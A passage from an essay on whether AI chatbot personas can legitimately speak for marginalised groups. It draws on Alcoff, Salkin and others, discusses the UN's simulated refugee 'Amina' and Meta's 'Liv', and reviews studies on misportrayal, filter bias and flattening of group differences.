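Alcoff asks speakers to examine their impulse to speak, in case it comes from a habit of teaching people they ought to listen to. A chatbot has no clear counterpart to that impulse, since it produces text in response to a user's message. Neuman thinks developers may one day give models lasting goals that make them interested parties. Even then, an interest in continuing to operate would not be a wish to dominate less privileged people. For now, the question is better put to the people who build and use chatbots. A company can explain why it built a character with a minority identity, and an official can explain why she asked a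 chatbot instead of calling the local association for the blind.

Alcoff's test of effects applies to a language model without this difficulty, because words can do damage whatever lay behind them. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) make a similar separation. They draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished the words of an utterance, the act a speaker performs in uttering them, and the effects that follow. With "Can you pass the salt?", the act is a request and the effect, if it succeeds, is that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat a model's outputs in the same way. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts, and the harm is their effect of entrenching a social hierarchy. They count some praise as demeaning, such as a statement that a group's members are so brave in adversity,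 because it reduces them to one flattering trait.

On their account, however, entrenchment happens when a model generates the text, so even an answer that nobody reads would do harm. Alcoff's version seems better because it requires an observer to find out where the words went. The officer's list may affect blind residents a good deal once councillors vote on it, but not while it is still in her drafts folder.

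### How an audience makes a spokesperson

People who assert something take on an obligation to defend it, and others can blame them if it proves false. No one can hold a model to anything in that way, so one objection to applying the argument is that a model only produces text and never speaks. The objection is a good reason not to blame software, but a group may still be affected when people treat the text as the group's voice.

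In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin argues that a person or group becomes an informal representative when, and because, an audience treats them as speaking or acting for others. She calls this audience conferral. An audience can do this in four ways. It can ascribe someone's statements to the group, treat them as a credible source on what the group values, rely on their word when trying to understand what members want, or invite them to stand in for members when members' interests are at stake. People do these things every day without thinking about representation. The role holds only for a particular audience and context, so one council committee may treat someone as representing blind residents even if nobody else does.

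Salkin writes about people and their organisations, so applying her account to software extends it beyond what she had in mind. Conferral itself is easy to extend, because councillors who read the officer's list to learn what blind residents want are relying on it in just the way she describes.

The duties that come with the role are much harder to transfer to a chatbot. In Salkin's view, a representative of an oppressed group must consult its members, be open with them, welcome their criticism, tolerate their dissent, and use her influence against their oppression. A chatbot can't owe anybody these things. Conferring the role on a chatbot can therefore give its output influence over a group while nobody has the matching duties, unless the developer or the user takes them on. Even human representatives of this kind are hard to remove. Salkin remarks in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences'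 *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* that nobody can impeach a person who wasn't elected.

Salkin also argues that an audience should treat someone as a representative only if it has concluded that it is reasonable to think that the person knows enough, that they are willing, that the group has authorised them or would do so, and that there is no unanswered presumption against treating them as a representative. The willingness condition makes no sense for a chatbot, and groups have rarely authorised one. Many human spokespeople would also fail this test, and Salkin admits that its conditions are hard to meet.

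Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, think an earlier version of her account gives audiences too much power. If an audience can make someone a representative just by taking her for one, a government could obtain a community's consent by talking only to the members who agree with it. They argue that someone speaks for a group only if the group authorises her, she means to speak for it, and the audience recognises that she is doing so.

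Townsend and Lupin draw their evidence from official consultations. In Uganda, organisations preparing a forest conservation programme divided local people into "communities" of bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, and invited "representatives" whom nobody had chosen. Townsend and Lupin call this "quieting", meaning that the audience believes it has heard the communities when they have not spoken.

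By this standard a chatbot never speaks for anyone, since it lacks authority and intent. That agrees with the objection that models only produce text, but it makes the situation worse, because councillors who take the officer's list as the residents' contribution put the residents in the same position as the Ugandan bricklayers. Salkin would not excuse the councillors either, because she holds that only a representative authorised by the group can make concessions in its name. The two accounts disagree about whether to call the chatbot a bad representative or no representative, but the councillors should reach the same decision under both.

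Townsend and Lupin are also concerned with people who become spokespersons against their will. One is an Aboriginal civil servant in Australia, whom the researcher Elizabeth Ganter interviewed under the name Jay. When colleagues asked him what Aboriginal people wanted, he told them to go and ask Aboriginal people. They still took his own opinions as "an Indigenous perspective", and eventually he responded to such questions with a blank face. Salkin calls such people conscripted, including those who don't know that an audience treats them as spokespersons.

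Something comparable happens to people whose web writing is used to train a language model. A blind woman who once complained online about a single bus stop may have influenced what a chatbot says about blind passengers everywhere. Jay could at least object, but the blind woman will never learn which answers her complaint affected. The comparison is imperfect because the chatbot's users don't know she exists, so they aren't treating *her* as anyone's representative.

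### An artificial refugee

*Does the United Nations need agents* (Albrecht, 2025) describes two characters that the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research presented the same year: Amina, a simulated refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, and Abdalla, a simulated commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group. Each is a talking video figure. When a user asks a question, the system searches a collection of surveys, reports, folklore, local news and social media posts that other AI software has gathered, and a language model writes a reply in the first person.

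Albrecht hopes that aid workers will ask Amina about refugees' needs, and suggests that the answers could help to persuade donors quickly about which population to prioritise. Donors who acted on these answers would be relying on them to understand what refugees want, which is one of Salkin's four forms of conferral.

To check accuracy, Albrecht took 20 questions from four real surveys that were not in the collection. A reply counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among refugees, and 16 did. But twelve of the questions called for a yes or a no, and "yes" was the most common answer to ten of those. Someone who knew nothing about Chad could have matched ten of the twelve by always answering yes, while Amina matched eight. Two of the four errors concerned schooling. One reply described the character as having some education, though 77 per cent of the women surveyed had none.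 The other described her children as having gone to school in Sudan in 2023, though 54 per cent of households reported that theirs had not. Albrecht describes the test as a preliminary pilot and asks readers to interpret it with caution.

The centre also had the two characters discuss what would make life better in the region. Abdalla endorsed more food, health care and schooling, and Amina said it was encouraging to hear this from someone in his position, but that he must act on it. Albrecht sees surprising points of agreement in this exchange and a possible sign of common ground. A simpler explanation is that both characters ran on the same avatar service, which uses OpenAI's models, and chatbots tend to be agreeable. Human Rights Watch and others have called the real force's actions crimes against humanity. A mediator who took the exchange as a sign that refugees were ready to compromise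 would credit them with a concession that none of them had made.

Albrecht recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur have the power to approve or change a character like Amina, which would partly supply the missing authorisation. Someone would still have to decide which organisations count, and Táíwò's warning about a group's best-placed members applies to that decision. In *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025), Albrecht says the characters are not a ready solution. He reports that some of the humanitarian practitioners and other specialists at a workshop objected that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". In Salkin's terms, these participants were declining to give the characters the role of speaking for refugees.

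### Meta's "Liv"

In 2023, Meta launched a set of AI characters, including Liv, whose Instagram profile described a "proud Black queer momma of two". The characters attracted new attention after a Meta executive told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as people's accounts do. In January 2025, Meta removed Liv and 27 others amid complaints of "digital blackface", according to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025). Meta said it removed them because a bug stopped users from blocking them.

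When the *Washington Post* columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv about its makers, the account replied that they were ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man (Fortune, 2025). This is poor evidence about Meta's staff, because a language model can produce a plausible answer about its origins without any information about them. Morrow (2025), in *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*, writes that the company's characters were prone to giving users false information. The case against Liv doesn't depend on these figures, because Meta had published a first-person profile of a mother who did not exist, whoever was on the team.

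When Attiah asked why people should engage with something so inaccurate and disrespectful, Liv's reply included "My existence currently perpetuates harm". This resembles the disclaimers that Alcoff criticised, in which a speaker confesses to his background and carries on as before. A human speaker could have stopped at that point, but Liv's account stayed up until Meta took it down.

Liv is a different case from Amina. Townsend and Lupin distinguish speaking *for* a group from speaking *as* a member of it, and Liv's profile did only the latter. Meta did not offer it as a source on what Black mothers need, and there is little sign that anyone used it as one. The closer parallel is Anne Cameron, who wrote in the first person as a Native woman. Her critics feared that she was displacing Native authors. The Clayman Institute's *Philosophy professor critically reflects on (non)descriptive representation*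 illustrates this type of argument with complaints that the singer Bono took attention that Africans might have had. Liv probably displaced few people, since the profiles had already stopped posting, according to Axios. The offence lay more in the impersonation and in what it suggested about whom Meta thought it needed to employ.

### Whether the alternative is silence

Albrecht defends characters like Amina partly by arguing that synthetic answers may be better than no data when war or an epidemic prevents interviewers from reaching anyone. Ordinary surveys also have faults, since interpreters are often untrained and people may tailor their answers to visitors who control the food supply. Alcoff's case against retreat also supports this defence, because silence leaves existing descriptions of a group in place. If a chatbot never mentioned blind passengers, it would help the council to plan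 a bus service that catered only for sighted ones.

Salkin says an outsider may properly speak for a group that needs a representative when a forum excludes its members, the task would burden them unfairly, the audience would discount what they said, they ask for outside help, or speaking would endanger them. Undocumented immigrants, for instance, risk deportation if they identify themselves. A chatbot's answer might be useful in several of these situations, but an outsider who speaks in place of an insider would still have all of a representative's duties.

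The danger of silence is a good argument for describing refugees, but it gives no reason to invent one, because in Metche a model could have summarised existing research instead. Albrecht could test Amina only because researchers had already surveyed refugees in Chad, and the character's own collection held dozens of further surveys and reports. From a third-person summary with dates and sources, an aid worker would have learned that 58 per cent of those asked had borrowed money. Asked the same question, Amina said yes and added a few sentences about the burden of debt.

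### Whether more testimony could close the gap

If a model is weak because it has learned about marginalised people mostly from outside their groups, developers might train it on more of what those people say. Whether this could work depends on what an outsider can learn about oppression from people who experience it.

Tilton (2022), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, examines the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis, which holds that dominant social positions strictly limit what people can know about important aspects of oppression they don't experience. She derives it from two claims in standpoint theory. The first is that only people in a marginalised position can achieve the corresponding standpoint, a worked-out critical understanding of how the oppression operates. The second is that people without that standpoint will miss something important. Sharon Crasnow states the first claim outright,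 and Patricia Hill Collins writes that the angle of vision arising from Black women's shared experience is "unavailable to others". If both claims are true, extra testimony can't help a language model much, because a model has never been in the position that the standpoint requires.

Tilton rejects the thesis, mainly by counterexample. In 1975 the white feminist Susan Brownmiller published an influential book on rape that relied on the racist myth of the Black rapist. Three years earlier Gerda Lerner, also white, had exposed that myth and its connection with the slander of Black women, and had credited Black women with seeing the connection first. Brownmiller's social position made her mistake more likely, but Lerner's example shows that the mistake was not inevitable. Tilton adds that the thesis gives privileged people an excuse to stay ignorant. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology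 of Deference*, Tilton and Toole make a similar criticism of habitual deference, which they think keeps people from learning to ask critical questions and look for evidence themselves. They want marginalised people included in inquiry instead.

Lerner's example is encouraging for developers because it suggests that important knowledge of oppression can be conveyed in words. But Lerner also had to judge that the women were right and the myth was wrong. A collection of web text may well contain both Lerner's account and Brownmiller's, and training to predict the next word rewards a model for continuing either one accurately. More testimony from Black women would make text like theirs more probable, but whether a given answer followed it would still depend on the prompt and on the annotators, who would need some of Lerner's judgement.

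Some knowledge may be impossible to pass on in words. Tilton discusses the philosopher Quill Kukla's example of disabled people, whose bodily experience gives them better evidence about the limits of a building's design. Kukla holds that being told about this experience is no substitute for having it. Tilton accepts that such advantages are real but thinks they do not amount to a standpoint. A model that can repeat a wheelchair user's complaint about one ramp may still miss the fault in another.

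Other testimony is never written down because people hold back when they expect an audience to misunderstand them. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this "testimonial smothering." Her example, taken from Kimberlé Crenshaw, is that some African Americans are reluctant to discuss domestic violence because listeners might take it as confirming a stereotype about Black men. Even if developers collected everything a group's members had said in public, they would still lack what those members had chosen not to say, and more would be missing where members had more reason to distrust their readers.

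## Outsiders' accounts in place of members' own

A persona prompt can lead a model to draw on what outsiders wrote about a marginalised group, even if the group's members have written a great deal about their own lives. This can happen because the prompt names an identity, and people seldom name their own identity when they write.

### Labels and authors

A blind woman who complains online that her train was late again has no reason to mention that she is blind. A newspaper feature on blind passengers uses the word "blind" throughout, whether or not the writer is blind. Because the feature contains the label, it probably has much more effect than her complaint on what a model writes when asked to speak as a blind person.

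An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages about buses that use the word "blind", 300 by blind people and 700 by sighted people. It also contains 2,000 passages about buses by blind people that never use the word. Lateness comes up in 60 per cent of the blind authors' passages, whether or not they use the word, but in only 10 per cent of the sighted authors' passages. Among the 1,000 passages that use the word, the share that mentions lateness is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25 per cent. A model that imitated those passages perfectly would mention lateness less than half as often as the blind authors do. The other 2,000 passages would not correct this, because nothing in them identifies their authors as blind.

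Wang and colleagues base their argument on this missing link between authors and text. They hold that a passage naming an identity is at least as likely to come from outside the group as from inside it, a claim they base on how people write rather than on a count of passages.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, looked for the link between text and its author where it is easiest to find, on websites' "about" pages. They collected 10.3 million sites with such pages, roughly three-quarters of which belonged to organisations. They found a social role, such as teacher or designer, on 78 per cent of the individuals' pages. They did not try to extract race or gender, because few "about" pages state either and guessing would introduce errors. So even pages written to explain who runs a site often omit the identities that persona prompts name.

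However, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that models can infer an author's identity from subtle features of a text, even when the author never states it. This is expected, since guessing who is writing helps a model predict the next word. Models may therefore have learned more about how members of a group write than their answers show when a prompt supplies only a label. Wang and colleagues found some support for this, as answers were often closer to those of Black participants when the prompt gave a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the words "Black man".

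### What filters remove

Developers also filter out some web text before training. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) reports an audit of four of these filters. Two are word lists, one of sexual terms (Shutterstock) and one of slurs (Hatebase). The other two, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, are programs trained to recognise toxic or abusive text. The audit also covered three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which was released with a safety benchmark.

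The team took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. They picked out sentences mentioning a gender or a region of origin and recorded how often each system flagged them. The table gives the percentages for the four systems with the clearest differences between groups.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central Americans |
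|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 99.3 |
| Llama-Guard | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Hatebase flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people, and Dolma and HateBERT flagged both about equally often. Qwen3Guard flagged mentions of non-binary people more often than mentions of men, MD-Judge flagged them less often, and Llama-Guard flagged both about equally often.

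The percentages apply only to sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't show that developers discard three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. The sexual word list matched almost every Central American sentence in this set, which suggests that many came from pornographic sites that sort their material by nationality.

In an earlier benchmark, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) searched Common Crawl for people listed in Wikidata, an open database related to Wikipedia, and counted how many mentions of them seven filters would remove. Filters aimed at harmful text removed between 0.1 and 4.2 per cent, and in nearly every case they removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. The Shutterstock list, for example, removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men.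 Filters that keep only text resembling a "high-quality" source removed far more, between 11 and 45 per cent, and took a larger share of mentions of men. People in Wikidata are mostly well known, so the rates may differ for others.

Stranisci and colleagues checked whether the removals made sense by having two linguistics undergraduates weigh the harm of keeping each of 500 sentences against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept described a drag queen character as a stand-in for the late activist Sylvia Rivera.

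These two figures do not hold for web text in general, because the team chose many of the sentences because filters and guardrails disagreed on them, and in such cases at least one system must be wrong. The students' judgements were not clear-cut either. In their notes, they cited the objectification of sex workers as a reason to remove 41 sentences and the visibility of sex workers as a reason to keep 22. Stranisci and colleagues recommend consulting the groups concerned, who might judge differently from two students.

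Both audits count who is mentioned in a text, not who wrote it, so they can't show whether filtering makes outsiders' accounts more dominant. Discarding an essay in which a queer writer reclaims a slur removes a member's own account, while discarding a pornographic advertisement that uses the word "transgender" probably does transgender people no harm. Stranisci and colleagues cite research finding that harm detectors do worst on text by the communities they are meant to protect. Lucy and colleagues could link pages to their makers, at least by region, and found a real but modest difference: one widely used set of quality rules removed 31 per cent of pages from East Asian sites and 26 per cent from northern European ones.

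### Comparing models with members and imitators

Wang and colleagues tested the consequences of the missing link by comparing models' answers with two sets of human answers. In-group portrayals are what members of a group say about themselves or from their own position, while out-group imitations are what non-members say about the group or as if they belonged to it. A model misportrays the group if its answers resemble the imitations more than the portrayals.

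The study covered 16 identities in the United States:

- Black, White and Asian people;
- women, men and non-binary people;
- Black women, Black men, White women and White men;
- Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z;
- people with attention deficit disorders, people with impaired vision, and people without disabilities.

For each identity, the team recruited 100 members and 100 non-members through an online platform for paid research participants, 3,200 people in all. In July and August 2023, they ran four models: Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, which are small models that anyone can download, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which were OpenAI's commercial models at the time. They prompted each model to speak from the perspective of a person with the given identity living in America, and collected 100 answers to each question.

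There were nine types of question. One was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two were about political opinions, on topics where answers to an earlier election survey had differed most by identity. For gender, these included immigration and gun regulation. Three were annotation tasks, in which participants judged whether messages were offensive or rewrote gloomy messages in a positive way. The last three were about reactions to imaginary situations or new technology, and were used to test separately whether identity prompts widen the range of answers.

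Participants answered in their own words, and there are many reasonable ways to measure how alike two pieces of writing are. Wang and colleagues used six measures:

- Two depend on shared vocabulary. The Jaccard distance between two answers is 1 minus the number of words and word pairs they share, divided by the number that appear in either. If 50 appear in total and the answers share 10, the distance is 0.8.
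- Two depend on meaning. A program called Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the lists.
- Two depend on a five-point scale, which records, for example, how challenging an answer makes life in the group seem. One compares average scores. The other is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement along the scale that would turn one set of scores into the other.

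The team first deleted phrases such as "as a woman", so that these could not account for a difference. They then compared the model's answers with the human ones in both vocabulary and meaning, calculating the average distance between them and the distance from each model answer to its nearest human answer. A comparison counted as misportrayal if the model's answers were closer to the imitations than to the portrayals by a statistically significant margin.

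With four models and six measures, each identity had 24 comparisons on the question about life in America and 48 across the two political questions.

### Which groups the models misportrayed

When asked what it is like to be a member of the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 23 of 24 for White people. If the models had been equally close to both, chance would have produced such a result in about one comparison in 40, which is fewer than one in each group's 24. The comparisons overlap, since all six measures use the same answers, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

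On political questions, the models were closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own accounts in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people. The count was 27 of 48 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and 15 for White people.

The gap could be statistically significant and still small. Wang and colleagues compared members' answers with those of non-members imitating them, and often found no significant difference. Where the two sets of human answers are nearly alike, it matters little which one a model is closer to. The sets differed more clearly for Black people and Black women, but Wang and colleagues do not single out either group as misportrayed by all four models.

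Some of the human participants may have used a language model to write their answers. One of the researchers checked the answers for four identities for signs of this. Among the people imitating women, 8 of 100 had probably used one, compared with none of the women themselves. For non-binary people, 6 imitators and 2 members probably had. The team kept these answers because they had no reliable way to filter them out. A model's output will resemble text from another model, especially on the measures that look for the nearest answer, so these answers could have inflated the counts for women and non-binary people. They can't by themselves explain a result as broad as 32 of 48, and for men, all the suspect answers came from members.

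The category of impaired vision is also broad, covering blind people, people with low vision and colour-blind people. A colour-blind person would be unlikely to make GPT-4's remark about not seeing the crowds at the border. If many of the 100 members were colour-blind, part of the measured distance came from the model answering as a blind person, which the prompt allowed. A council that wanted to know about blind passengers would need to compare the model's answers with those of blind people only.

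Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal in the annotation tasks, because neither people's real identities nor the models' personas made much difference to the answers. They conclude that using a model in place of people is easier to defend for this kind of work, for instance when labelling a dataset by hand would cost too much.

That conclusion covers the annotator's identity, but not that of the person whose text the model is judging. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* examined the effect of the author's identity by varying names and dialect. The models associated Arab and Black names with negative character traits and Hispanic names with poverty, and they rated all four minority groups in the study lower on self-discipline. The standard check, comparing a small sample of a model's labels with human ones, would probably not reveal these patterns.

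### The result for White people

Alcoff was concerned about privileged people describing less privileged ones. But White personas had the highest count on the question about life in America, even though models that simply repeated what privileged people say should portray White Americans well.

To explain the misportrayal, Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race because they treat it as the norm, so a passage that calls someone White is likely to come from a person who isn't. Passages that mention non-binary people or people with impaired vision are also likely to come from outsiders, because others discuss these groups so much in public. On this account, misportrayal depends on who uses a group's label, so a model will misportray groups powerful enough never to need their label as well as groups so marginal that others do most of the labelling.

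This is still a hypothesis, because the study examined the models' output, not their training text. A researcher could test it by estimating, for each identity, what share of the training passages using its label came from members, and checking whether models misportray an identity's members more when that share is lower.

Another of the study's results suggests that outsiders' text only partly explains the models' distortions. People imitating a racial group tended to describe life in it as harder than its members did, and the models described it as harder still. GPT-4 exaggerated the difficulty more for White men and White women than for Black men and Black women. A model that only repeated outsiders' accounts would have matched the imitators. Perhaps annotators had rewarded sympathetic answers, and the model had learned to describe any identity named in a prompt as a burden. But Wizard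 Vicuna Uncensored, whose developer had removed moralising examples from its training data, also misportrayed groups, so annotators' preferences are unlikely to be the full explanation either.

Privilege therefore doesn't seem to predict well which groups a model will misportray, but it still matters for Alcoff's test of effects because it changes how much harm a bad description does. Most American officials know plenty of White people and can recognise a false description of them, but many know no non-binary people, or none who have told them they are non-binary, and the model's account may be the only one they read. White personas also did much better on political opinions, which pollsters and campaigns usually want to know.

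### Evidence from newer models

In the final version of their study, published in 2025, Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would have the same faults as long as developers trained them to predict ordinary web text. They made no claim about other kinds of training, such as training on text that records who wrote it. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of their comparison of members and imitators using 2026 models. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, from October 2026, still cites their paper for the risk of misportrayal. Other researchers have run related tests on newer models.

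At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues presented *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, which examines whether models could replace people in research on stereotypes. They compared how 193 human annotators and five open-source models rated 50 intersectional groups, which combine several identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups, such as heterosexual White men, more positively. On average, the Wasserstein distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, which the team derived from the variation within the human ratings.

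Arif Khan and colleagues also compared how closely the models matched human ratings for different subgroups, and treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of unequal treatment. All five models fell below that threshold on disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. In this test, unlike Wang and colleagues', the annotators rated groups rather than describing their own lives. The results show that the models rated marginalised groups more harshly than people in general did, but not how far either set of ratings was from what members would say.

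In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) collected members' own words. Without mentioning AI, they asked people recruited online six questions about themselves, including their average day, values and skills. After discarding suspect responses, they had 756 texts from 126 people. In May 2025, they gave the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, using personas that matched the participants. Each model was given four personas per participant, from one that stated only race to one that also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512.

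To find the words that set a group apart, the team compared how often each word appeared in that group's personas and in the White ones. They calculated each word's log odds ratio, adjusted it for how common the word was overall, and divided it by its standard error. They counted a word as distinctive if the result was above 1.96 or below -1.96.

The distinctive words for Black personas included "resilience", "jazz", "justice" and "Atlanta". Hispanic personas had "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "arroz" (rice), and Native American ones had "ancestor", "elders" and "wisdom". Distinctive words for the real Black participants included "analytical", "career" and "tech", and those for the real Hispanic participants included "technical", "science" and "God". Giving personas a full profile did not stop them from overusing racial markers. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes,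 researchers report* describes a 50-year-old African American woman persona who talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Real participants might raise one or two such topics, but they talked more about work, parenting, volunteering and their health.

Real people's words can match stereotypes too. The distinctive words of the Asian participants included "math" and "anime", which a reader would probably have called stereotyping if a model had written them. Such a word in a single answer is therefore weak evidence of misportrayal. The personas misportrayed people by using so many such words so often.

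A harder problem for this study is that the prompts assigned the models a race, while nobody asked the human participants to write about theirs. A person told to answer "as a Black woman" might also bring up topics she would otherwise have left out. The White personas are a partial check. Their prompts also named a race, yet their distinctive words were mostly plain ones such as "town", "hiking" and "work", so naming a race doesn't always produce cultural references. But the study didn't include people writing as members of a group they didn't belong to, so it can't show whether the personas resembled outsiders' accounts in particular.

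The personas' answers were also more positive than the participants'. On a scale from −1 to +1, one sentiment-scoring program gave Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48. This looks like the opposite of the negative ratings that Arif Khan and colleagues found, but the difference may come from the task. A chatbot trained to be agreeable is likely to describe its persona in flattering terms, whereas a rating scale forces a model to rank groups. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues argue that the flattery makes stereotypes harder to notice, and an automatic check for hostile language would not flag an answer about resilience and ancestral wisdom.

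*Before You Poll with LLMs (2026)* tested later models, GPT-5.1 and a version of Gemini, on American political parties. Personas of Republicans and Democrats read briefing material and then answered questions about the opposing party or their own. GPT-5.1's personas shifted in the wrong direction on questions about the opposing party, while Gemini's did so on questions about their own party. The paper concludes that GPT-5.1 follows a stereotype of hostility to opponents and Gemini a stereotype of loyalty to one's own side. Parties are not marginalised groups, but the difference between the models suggests that developers' choices affect such distortions, since both models presumably learned from much the same web.

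A model can therefore respond strongly to an identity without responding correctly. Wang and colleagues had already found that their models' answers varied more between identities than people's answers did, and more than even the imitations did. *Population Fidelity (2026)* measures strength and correctness separately. It divides how much a model's answers differ between groups by how much real answers differ in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. It then checks whether the same pairs of groups are far apart in both. If the ratio is above 1 and the pattern of differences is unrelated to the real one, the paper calls the result "over-steerability without social fidelity". A researcher who saw only that the personas disagreed with each other might mistake this result for realism.

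### Where personas match people

Models have also done well at standing in for people. *StereoTales (2026)* summarises early work in which GPT models reproduced the results of classic experiments, including Milgram's study of obedience and the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can refuse. The models also came close to people's average moral judgements.

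These successes are compatible with the failures. Wang and colleagues point out that they chose questions on which identity makes a difference, looked at individual answers instead of averages, and let people write freely. A model can predict how participants as a whole will split a sum of money without having information specific to blind participants. A minority's answers also have little effect on an overall average, so a model could predict those answers badly and still match the average.

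*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings? (2026)* offers more encouraging evidence. It built personas from different amounts of personal data and compared their predictions with real survey answers. The personas with richer data beat the baseline on most measures of accuracy. This fits the missing-authors explanation, because a prompt containing a person's own information no longer depends on a label to find text like hers. But personas that beat a baseline may still not match a group's members, and building them requires collecting data from real people first.

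## Loss of differences within a group

A model can report a group's most common opinion correctly and still mislead by leaving out the members who disagree. If the council officer interviewed a hundred synthetic blind residents and all of them asked for the extra stop outside the clinic, she might have the majority view right, but the councillors would never hear from the resident who counts stops and wants fewer. Researchers use the term "flattening" when a model's answers vary less than those of the group's real members.

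Wang and colleagues tested for flattening in the answers they had collected for 16 American identities by measuring how much the answers varied in wording and meaning, and how many points on a five-point scale they covered. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than people did. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only about three of the five points in 100 answers.

When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often described how hard it is when people ignore one's pronouns. Many non-binary people have this trouble, but unlike the real participants, the models made it sound uniform. One participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary. An employer who read only the models' answers might think that a rule about saying "they" would be enough.

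### Why typical answers crowd out the rest

The training penalty can't fully explain the loss of differences within a group. Wang and colleagues blame this penalty, which rewards a model for producing likelier text. But in the earlier example of ten sentences about blind passengers, a model that always wrote "help" would incur a large penalty on the three that said "information", so perfect training would preserve the 70 to 30 split.

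Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For the ten sentences, that chance is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. For a model that gave "help" a probability of 0.9, it would rise to 0.82. They prove that the gap between the two figures, here 0.24, can never exceed the square root of the model's excess penalty, the amount by which its average penalty exceeds the lowest possible one. As training drives the excess towards zero, the gap must also shrink towards zero.

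Real training doesn't go that far, and models' answers can be either less or more varied than people's. Skobelev and colleagues gave survey questions to four small models trained to follow instructions. For three of them, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as answers from two real respondents. On programming tasks, some models' solutions were more varied than people's.

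The proof also concerns only the text a model trains on. A model could reproduce the full range of what journalists write about non-binary people and still miss most of the differences among non-binary people themselves. And a user who sets the model to always give its most probable answer discards variety it has learned. If "help" had a probability of 0.7 and the alternative 0.3, the model would then write "help" every time.

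Training on annotators' rankings, or preference training, gives a stronger reason to expect flattening. Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which annotators favoured conventional answers, the kind a model already found likely, even over equally correct ones. The training then exaggerates whatever the annotators favour. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the strength of that penalty, β, determines how much exaggeration there is. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the best possible result of such training when raters choose between two answers. If a share p of the raters prefers answer y, the trained model's probability for y is proportional to

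π₀(y) × p^(1/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability before preference training. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely, β is 0.1, and raters split 80 to 20. Odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the minority's answer all but disappears. A split of 55 to 45 becomes odds of about 7.4 to 1, so an answer that 45 per cent of raters preferred would appear about 12 per cent of the time.

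No real model reaches this theoretical optimum exactly. Some exaggeration is also useful, because raters make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that in the preference data they used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and that much of this disagreement was probably random error. But the formula does not distinguish a rater's mistake from a considered minority opinion.

### The effect of preference training in experiments

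*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether preference training makes a simulated population more uniform. The study compared ten small open models in five pairs. In each pair, only one model had gone through preference training, which used rankings from people or another AI model.

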